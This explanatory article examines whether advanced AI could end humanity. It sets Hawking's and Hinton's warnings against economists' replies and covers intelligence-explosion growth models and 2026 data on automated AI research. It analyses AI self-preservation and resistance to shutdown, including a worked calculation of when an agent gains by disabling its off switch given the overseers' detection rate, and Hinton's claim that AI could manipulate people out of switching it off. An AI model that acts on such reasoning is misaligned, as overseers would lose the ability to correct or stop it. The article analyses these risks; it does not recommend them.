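# Could advanced AI end the human race? The warnings of Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton and the replies of economists

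## The question, the terms and the people on each side

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as writing, translating, programming and proving theorems. Most current systems are neural networks, programs that learn from very large numbers of examples instead of following rules written by programmers. For more than a decade, some scientists have warned that much more capable AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Stephen Hawking, the British cosmologist, gave the best-known version of this warning in 2014. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has given similar warnings since 2023.

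Economists approach the question by studying how new machines affect work, wages and output. Many of them expect AI to spread through the economy much as electricity and computers did. Some think the extinction argument is wrong, and a few have included the chance of extinction in their equations. These positions are distinct, because a forecast of modest growth from AI does not by itself show whether people will survive.

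### The terms

Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a lasting loss of control to machines. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm from which humanity could still recover.

Suppose an AI system helps a terrorist group design a virus. The result is a catastrophe if the virus kills a tenth of the world's population and the survivors rebuild, and extinction if it kills everyone. Now suppose instead that AI systems come to run the world's governments, armies and factories, and keep people fed but never give back any decision that matters. That outcome is existential even though nobody has died, because humanity has permanently lost control over its own future.

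Public debate often blurs these differences. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who developed the method of training chatbots on human feedback, defines an AI takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth in place of people, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In September 2026 he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and added that "most people could die". Semafor quoted him under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). But the death of most people would still leave survivors, so Christiano was describing an existential risk, of which extinction is only the worst version.

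Superintelligence means an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less demanding. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) defines it as the point where leading models match any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for either. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. If a shopkeeper tells a system to raise the sales figures and it edits the ledger, that is a small alignment failure. The same failure would be more serious in a system that nobody could overrule. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned of this danger for two decades, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field is aiming at superintelligence and that "we don't know how to do that safely".

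People in the field also use the shorthand p(doom) for a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out, some speakers mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Estimates also cover different periods. In December 2024, Hinton put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. In September 2026, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. Because the outcomes and periods differ, the similar figures don't show that the two agree.

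### From Hawking to Coxon

Hawking said in 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because machines that redesign themselves would outpace slow biological evolution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this worry its academic form the same year in his book *Superintelligence*. By 2016, as Carvalho notes, Hawking held that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which.

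For some years the subject was discussed mostly by philosophers and a small group of computer scientists. In 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it with Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, and several hundred researchers and public figures. The signatories also included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems.

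The statement was easy to sign because it was short. It does not say how likely extinction is, when it might happen or how it would come about, so it is good evidence that many informed people took the danger seriously in 2023, but not that they agreed on anything more precise.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a post on X, quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, replied within minutes that Coxon was right about what they believe.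 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The next day Hinton told the BBC that the figure was "not unreasonable".

Both men's remarks were narrower than the headlines. Hubinger wrote in the same reply that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then does the same research faster. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared the pressure to do so later. He also left before any of his shares vested, which makes it hard to read his post as an attempt to talk up the company's value. A writer in Prospect found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation should set off a political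 scramble when the claims were years old.

### Five claims inside one warning

The warning is easier to judge as five claims than as a single prediction, because a critic may accept four of them and still think the conclusion is false.

1. AI will come to exceed people at most work, including research, planning and persuasion.
2. It will do so soon, within years or a few decades.
3. Such systems may pursue aims that conflict with ours. Hinton's version is that a system given a harmless goal may adopt subgoals, aims that help with the goal it was given, and that getting rid of people could be among them.
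4. If it came to a conflict, the AI could prevail.
5. Nobody will stop it in time.

Because the claims form a chain, small disagreements about each add up to a large one about the whole. A reader who gives each of the five claims an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of about 33%. A second reader who gives each claim 60% ends at about 8%. (The 80% and 60% are invented for illustration.) Neither reader takes an extreme view of any single claim, yet the first thinks extinction is a serious possibility and the second thinks it is fairly unlikely.

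The argument also doesn't strictly need every step in the list. A superintelligence that arrived in 2090 could be as deadly as one that arrived in 2030. The date matters mainly because it determines how long people have to solve alignment or pass laws. Axios describes two broad routes to catastrophe, one in which humans turn very powerful AI into a weapon and one in which they lose control of it. Only the second requires a machine with aims of its own that conflict with human aims.

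People who warn of the danger differ on whether anyone will step in. Coxon said Anthropic's staff were locked in a race because they believe nobody else will act responsibly, but he called himself optimistic about coordination and thought agreements between American companies to slow down had become more feasible. Christiano, speaking in Toronto in November 2026, put the chance of an AI takeover at about even if the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, he added that the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic political responses.

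Critics among AI researchers dispute other steps in the argument. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that talk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown, so he denies that AI would turn on people and win. His main fear is that a few companies will control AI and, through it, what everybody reads. A second group of critics, many of them scholars of technology and society, objects to the emphasis on extinction. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, quoted in Prospect, says that regulation built around "a future fantasy" neglects the power that technology companies already hold. His argument is about what governments should focus on, so it could be sound even if all five claims were true, and it does not refute any of them.

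### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The leading AI systems now do expert work in many fields, but unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing, and a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Rankings change quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led one widely used index in November, and on November 26 Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, but judged it bad at software engineering. The systems still get plain facts wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score at its release on a test of factual recall and invented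 answers, but that score was 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited by Axios, judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, since they would need to be much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

How fast this is changing bears on the word "soon". METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the recent acceleration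 to AI itself, though human researchers still directed the work. Employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a reason to be careful with self-reported productivity, although the two figures measure different things.

The 1.9 estimate is also uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder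 of Anthropic, argued that the redacted details would show others how to go faster, in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also relayed METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

So the process Hubinger fears has partly begun, with people still in charge of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

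### Three groups of economists

Economists who forecast absorption regard AI as a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy eventually uses, and they expect its diffusion, the spread from invention to everyday use, to take a long time. They dispute both that AI will exceed people at most work and that it will do so soon. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, are in this group. In *Power and Progress* (2023) they expected AI to lower wages for many people without creating mass joblessness. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes their scenarios as negative but not catastrophic. Absorption can still be harsh, and Carvalho considers the Industrial Revolution a cataclysm for the people who lived through it. Economists who make these forecasts usually don't address whether a superintelligence, if one were built, would share our aims.

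The economists who reject the extinction argument outright disagree with its supporters about whether an AI could prevail over humanity and whether the rest of the world would have time to respond. Robin Hanson of George Mason University has argued since 2008, when he had a long public debate with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that progress in AI will come gradually and from many competing developers, so no single system will get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. One can hold this view and still expect AI to surpass people at nearly everything.

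Economists who model the risk mostly leave others to judge the five claims. They take a probability of extinction as an input and ask how much of it a society should accept in return for faster growth or longer lives. Charles Jones of Stanford is the best known of them. He had earlier built a model with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in which AI boosts growth by automating human tasks. If AI also automates the production of new ideas, income per person in the model becomes infinite in finite time. Nobody offers that as a literal forecast, but it shows how far apart economists can be on growth alone, before they consider survival.

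Carvalho fits none of the three groups well. He thinks AI may turn out to be an ordinary technology, but he explores a case, which he calls a tail risk, in which it does not. In that case, a small elite owns AI systems and robots that always obey it and do everything it once needed other people for. The elite then loses its reasons to keep up schools, welfare and democracy, and leaves most of humanity destitute and "possibly exterminated".

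## Hawking's warning and the argument from self-improving machines

### What Hawking said between 2014 and 2018

Hawking set out his concern at length in May 2014, in an article for The Independent written with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. A Hollywood film about a superhuman machine prompted the article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. The four wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They expected autonomous weapons first, then economic upheaval, and later machines that could out-invent researchers and manipulate leaders. They described an "explosive transition" as possible but not certain, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few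 non-profit institutes did serious research on the problem.

Hawking's famous sentence came seven months later, in reply to an interviewer's question about the software he used to communicate. He had motor neurone disease and was using a new system from Intel. Its software, from the British company Swiftkey, used a basic form of AI to learn how he thought and suggest his next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he said the primitive forms of AI built so far had already proved very useful, but he feared something that could match or surpass people. Such a machine "would take off on its own", he said, and improve its own design "at an ever increasing rate". Humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". The report gives no date or probability from him.

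In October 2015 Hawking answered questions from the public on Reddit, and *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted his answers. A teacher of AI complained that the press made Hawking sound as if he believed in evil machines. Hawking agreed that the press often got it wrong, and replied that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". His example was an engineer running a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without having anything against ants. When another questioner asked if he meant the AI of the day, he said he meant future AI. He added that researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would come, and that people shouldn't trust anyone who claimed to know whether it would come in their lifetime.

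His tone varied after that. At the opening of a research centre in Cambridge in October 2016, he said that AI could develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours, according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. That phrase fits awkwardly with the anthill, where the engineer's project would drown the ants even if nothing willed it. Both ideas appear in his last book, published after his death in 2018, as the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) shows. In the autumn of 2017 he told Wired that AI would eventually replace humans entirely. About a week later, in Lisbon, he said that AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation or the worst, and "We just don't know". Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*,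 reports both remarks. The Wired remark is a flat prediction, but most of his other statements are conditional, and he usually mentioned benefits too, such as an end to disease and poverty.

### The argument behind the warning

Hawking's statements together form one argument. In the 2016 speech he saw no deep difference between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve, so computers can in theory equal human intelligence and then exceed it. Once a machine designs AI better than people do, Hawking wrote in 2015, it can improve itself without human help, and the result may be machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails. People can't keep up, because their brains evolve far too slowly. Finally, the machine's goals may differ from ours, and it may take resources that people are using. Hawking cited Steve Omohundro, who argued that a very intelligent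 machine would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its goal, because both help with nearly any goal.

That final step is necessary because being superseded does not by itself mean extinction. Chess programs superseded the human champions decades ago without harming them. A machine that repeatedly redesigned itself would not necessarily be lethal without some conflict with humans over goals or resources.

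Hawking was not an AI researcher, and the 2014 article credits the self-improvement step to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. Good's 1965 paper, which Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) records earlier versions of these ideas. Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control,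 and Good had sketched the intelligence explosion by 1959.

Barrat notes that people who quote Good usually leave out two things. The paper opens by saying that the survival of man depends on building the machine early, so Good began as an enthusiast. The line about the last invention also applies only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in The Decoder's *The coming technological singularity*, objected that Good had not followed this through, since such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. Good's former assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. Nobody did,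 which doesn't refute the mechanism he described, but that mechanism can't be used to predict when such a machine will be built.

The word "unquestionably" in Good's argument is too strong, because he showed that improvement could continue without people but not that the steps would stay large. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but the first improves on its maker by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, yet the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

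The first replies to Hawking mostly did not address this point. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that full AI was probably a few decades off and that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". But he conceded that nobody could know if a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or destroy us. Hawking used almost the same words in Lisbon in 2017, as The National's *AI could be 'worst event in the history of our civilisation'* reports. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London also took a less pessimistic view, according to Ingram, writing for the college. A reply in The Conversation shared Hawking's concern. It cited a 1967 warning by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, that machine intelligence would arrive suddenly, with researchers going from no experience of any serious machine intelligence to having a very intelligent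 machine in a month or so. The writer added that computer systems could also get out of control unintentionally, through errors in machines to which people had delegated too much.

### Testing the "take off" step

A small equation shows what has to be true for a machine to take off. Let *A* stand for AI capability, starting at 1, and suppose that the pace of improvement depends only on how capable the AI already is:

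dA/dt = A^φ

The left side is the capability added per unit of time *t*. The exponent φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how strongly present capability speeds up the next improvement. Progress starts at the same pace for every value of φ, because 1 to any power is 1, but after that the pace depends on φ.

With φ = 0.5, dividing both sides by √A and integrating gives 2√A = t + 2, so A = (1 + t/2)². With φ = 1, the solution is the exponential A = e^t. With φ = 1.5, the same method gives A = (1 − t/2)^(−2), which goes to infinity as t approaches 2.

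| | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability at t = 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Capability at t = 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| Capability at t = 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| Time for the first doubling | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Each later doubling | takes 41% longer than the one before | takes the same time | takes 29% less time than the one before |

The last row shows how a quantity can become infinite by a fixed date. When φ is 1.5, the doublings take 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 and so on, and these intervals add up to exactly 2 even though there are infinitely many of them. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and technologists borrowed the word. No real machine reaches it, because chips, electricity and the laws of physics stop the process first. The useful part of the example is the growth before that point, when capability goes from 4 to 400 in less time than it took to go from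 1 to 4.

Hawking's phrase "at an ever increasing rate" could mean growth in absolute or percentage terms. With φ = 0.5, the machine adds more capability in each period than in the last, but its percentage growth rate falls from 100% per unit of time at the start to 50% at t = 2 and 17% at t = 10. Capability at t = 10 is still 36 times the starting level, so a low φ would not prevent machines from passing people, but it would give people more time to anticipate it.

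### What φ means in research, and why economists expect it to be low

Two effects determine φ in any field of research. Earlier discoveries help researchers make later ones, as better microscopes help biologists, which raises φ. But researchers also make the easy discoveries first, so each new one takes more work, which lowers φ.

In the standard model, which Charles Jones published in 1995, the output of new ideas depends on the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. The parameter φ measures how strongly that stock affects the discovery of new ideas. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues applied this approach in 2020 and found φ well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If φ is 0.5 and twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, a field needs 41%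 more researchers each time its technology doubles to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Steady progress in computer chips, for example, has taken an ever larger research effort. Progress can still speed up while each step gets harder if research effort grows enough, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out.

Bloom and colleagues studied industries in which people did the research, and better chips don't increase the number of researchers. In Hawking's scenario, AI does the research, so a more capable AI is also a larger and better research staff. Capability then enters the equation twice, once as the stock of ideas (an exponent of 0.5 in the example) and once as the workforce (an exponent of 1 if doubling capability doubles the effective staff). The exponents add up to 1.5. An economist can therefore accept that ideas are getting harder to find and still expect a take-off, if machines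 can take over all of the research. If they take over only part of it, or spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, the second exponent is much smaller and the sum may stay below 1.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose growth model was discussed earlier, express this condition as a single differential equation. The outcome depends on whether self-improvement outweighs diminishing returns, as World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus of Yale asked whether growth across the whole economy could take off. He concluded that this depends on how easily information and computing can substitute for ordinary inputs such as labour. If they substitute poorly, scarce inputs hold output back however capable computers become. His tests suggested that a singularity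 was not near. That result concerns economic output, however, and a machine could become dangerously capable even in an economy growing at 3%.

### The evidence of 2026

Until recently, nobody could check any of this against AI itself, because AI did very little AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It collects the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development under no more than broad human oversight, and by August it did 26%, though Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings behind this second measure. At OpenAI, the median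 researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 by late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes.

These figures show how much the companies use AI, or in OpenAI's case only how much that use costs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process in which each improvement adds to the capacity for the next. The share of code written by AI is an especially rough guide, because typing code may never have been the slow part of the work.

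One of METR's experiments looked at the improvements themselves, using a public contest in which entrants try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over the course of the contest, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's rough estimate that each further 1% of speed now took people about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then had six AI models start from the March 2026 record, with budgets of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such agents to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and cite several well-known researchers who thought AI was so far picking only the low-hanging fruit. The paper dates from April 2026, and companies have released stronger models since.

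METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving in October at 1.9 times their earlier rate. That estimate measures pace but doesn't determine the value of φ. If a new tool made every researcher 1.9 times as fast and φ stayed at 0.5, progress would nearly double at once and then slow in percentage terms, as it did before. A single speed-up can't show whether each gain in capability produces a large enough further gain to cause a take-off.

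Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists from METR and several American universities, tried to estimate this directly by asking under what condition AI could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power. Their condition is a more general form of φ > 1, in which the effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries plus the effect that runs through more capable AI must exceed 1. When they fit the model to the available data, they find that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI performance, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is about 9%. Over ten points, research productivity would multiply by 2.4 at 9% per point and by 4 at 15%.

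So if the numbers are right, the feedback exists but is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The numbers may well be wrong. The 9% comes from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, so the true figure may be lower. But Cunningham and colleagues find that the effect has been growing. Two of them wrote in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and a first draft, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

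Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, but think that newer systems are probably getting close. They estimate that once AI does all of the research, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of people. The paper uses a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort, which is above 1 exactly when φ is above 1 in the equation with machines as the researchers. It takes its values of *r* from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates in three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

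The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the 9% describes today's partly automated laboratories, while the range of 1.2 to 1.9 describes a fully automated one that doesn't exist. Whether a reader expects an explosion depends mostly on whether they accept the assumption that "nothing else got in the way".

Computing power is the most serious obstacle. Researchers test new ideas by running experiments, and a thousand brilliant machines sharing the same chips are not much better than ten. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data rule out an explosion from software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they must. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at full scale, though better methods of extrapolation could help. Training runs are a second limit, since they can take three months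 or more however clever the designer is. A third is research that AI can't do well, such as judging which problems are worth the effort. Even full automation might not remove the delay. Phil Trammell, a co-author of Cunningham's, argued in a July 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on how much research can go on in parallel could delay a singularity.

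Some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion sooner. The AI Futures Project titled its November 2026 update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All* (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). On the evidence above, an explosion that soon is possible, but the feedback would have to strengthen quickly and the shortage of chips for experiments would have to matter little. The companies hold the data that could settle how much the shortage matters.

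Even if AI did begin to improve itself rapidly, the gains might not extend to all its capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training more efficient, from the broad ones that other work requires, and the narrow ones could improve quickly while the broad ones improved slowly. A system that is superb at tuning its own training code may still be unable to run a factory or defeat an army. Chan and colleagues accept that AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

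They worry most about the reverse case, where broad capabilities arrive quickly and people have dropped out of the research. Fewer people would then understand the systems well enough to notice a fault, and a system with the wrong goals could pass them on to the successors it builds. Defences could also fall behind. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. They describe human extinction as the most extreme possible result of a loss of control, but give no probability for it.

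## Hinton's warning and the argument from goals people did not choose

### Why Hinton changed his mind in 2023

Hinton came to the subject later than Hawking, and from inside the field. He had spent most of his career trying to make neural networks more intelligent, and he assumed that machines much cleverer than people were far off. In spring 2023 he told MIT Technology Review, "I have suddenly switched my views", in an interview quoted by the newsletter Ben's Bites. TRT World reported that in May he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that until very recently he had thought the crisis was a long way off.

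Comparing digital computers with brains changed Hinton's mind. A neural network stores what it has learned as weights, the numbers that set how strongly each simulated neuron affects the others. During training, a program shows the network an example, measures the error in its answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Because the weights are numbers in a file, engineers can run a thousand identical copies, give each one different text and average the shifts. When every copy applies the average, each learns from all of the text despite reading only a thousandth of it. In one day, each copy gets the benefit of a thousand days of reading, or nearly three years.

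People cannot do this, because no two brains have the same wiring and the connection strengths from one would be useless in another. A teacher has to put what she knows into sentences, and the pupil has to rebuild it from them. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton asked whether digital intelligence is simply a better form of intelligence than ours. Digital knowledge is also harder to lose, because a stored file of weights will run on any suitable computer, whereas a person's knowledge dies with the brain.

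The comparison explains well how one program can know more than any person, but it is weaker as a forecast of superintelligence. Pooling multiplies a chatbot's experience, but a chatbot also needs far more words than a child does to learn to talk. Copies pool their learning this way only while engineers are training them. After release, a model's weights usually stay fixed, and its copies can inform each other only by exchanging messages, much as people do. The comparison also gives no reason to think such a system would turn against people, so Hinton needs a separate argument about goals.

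### How a harmless goal could lead to a struggle for control

Hinton distinguishes people misusing AI, which he told Fortune is "already here", from AI itself becoming a bad actor. He said on a podcast, quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, that most of the risk, and all of the short-term risk, comes from people misusing AI. The argument about subgoals concerns only the danger from AI itself.

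An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions, can't do much unless it can break a task into parts, or subgoals. In the 2025 interview, Hinton gave the example of someone who wants to travel from Switzerland to North America and first has to get to an airport. Developers therefore give agents the ability to form subgoals.

Most subgoals serve one task, but a few, such as gaining control over one's surroundings and staying switched on, help with nearly every task. Hinton first called the latter a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself. Nobody has to build the instinct in, because a system that can plan will work out that it can't finish the job if it doesn't survive. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to make hyperintelligent robots for killing Ukrainians, and would let them work out how best to do it.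 Such robots might decide that they needed more power, more energy for their chips or many copies of themselves, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Putin by neváhal. Nobelista varuje před "docela děsivými" riziky umělé inteligence*.

This reasoning depends on how often overseers catch an agent that tries to disable its off switch, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent values only finishing its task, succeeds 90% of the time if nobody interferes, and has a 10% chance of being switched off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If disabling the switch takes effort that lowers the 90% to 89% but removes the risk of a shutdown, the agent does better by disabling it. But if its overseers catch half of all such attempts and end the task when they do, an agent that tries it has only about a 45% chance of success and does better to leave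 the switch alone. If the agent becomes clever enough that they catch only one attempt in fifty, that chance rises to 87%, and disabling the switch is again the better choice.

The agent's goal stays the same throughout and only its ability to avoid being caught changes, so good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence about a stronger system with the same goal. By the same calculation, there is a remedy, at least on paper. If the agent gives enough weight to something else, such as letting its overseers stop it, resisting them is not worth a few extra points of success.

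Hinton next argues that a more intelligent system would get its way, even though software has no hands and people can unplug it, because it could manipulate people. He said in 2023 that these systems will have learned how to do this from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli, and that if they can't pull levers themselves "they can certainly get us to pull levers". In January 2026 he told BBC Newsnight that an advanced system could talk people out of shutting it down, according to The News International's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns of humanity’s biggest AI mistake*. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that when he returned to the programme in September, he said AI could cause complete chaos "just by talking to people". Persuasion weakens the idea that someone could always pull the plug, though getting many separate people to cooperate would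 be harder than persuading a single careless operator.

He supports this by asking how many examples there are of a less smart thing controlling a much smarter one (Mind Revolution, *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*). Examples are easy to find when the gap is small. Generals command physicists, and voters dismiss experts. Hinton is asking about a much wider gap, and there is little evidence on either side because people have never dealt with anything more intelligent than themselves. Other animals don't control us, but they also didn't build us, choose what we learned or test us before releasing us.

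### Omohundro, Bostrom and the step that needs most support

The argument predates Hinton's change of mind. Omohundro's 2008 version, which Hawking cited, holds that such a system would try to stop others from changing its goals, as well as to survive and gain resources. In 2003, Bostrom described a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which turns the Earth and then parts of space into paper clip factories, as Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* recounts. He later divided the reasoning into two claims: almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, and most final goals lead to the same few subgoals.

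In November 2026, Hinton restated Bostrom's claim about intelligence, saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things". A system "wants" a result in this sense if it keeps choosing whatever brings that result closer, whether or not it has feelings. Hinton's contribution was to apply the argument to the systems companies now sell, which can do tasks such as planning a holiday that no machine could do when Omohundro and Bostrom wrote.

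In a September 2026 interview with The Atlantic, Hinton imagined an AI whose task is to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In his example, a moderately intelligent agent would decide that the best way is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that the people who set the task wanted a better world to live in. Hinton thus accepts a common objection to the paper clip story, that a superintelligence would understand what we meant. But a system can understand an intention without caring about it, and he thinks present systems mainly aim to achieve whatever goal they have been given.

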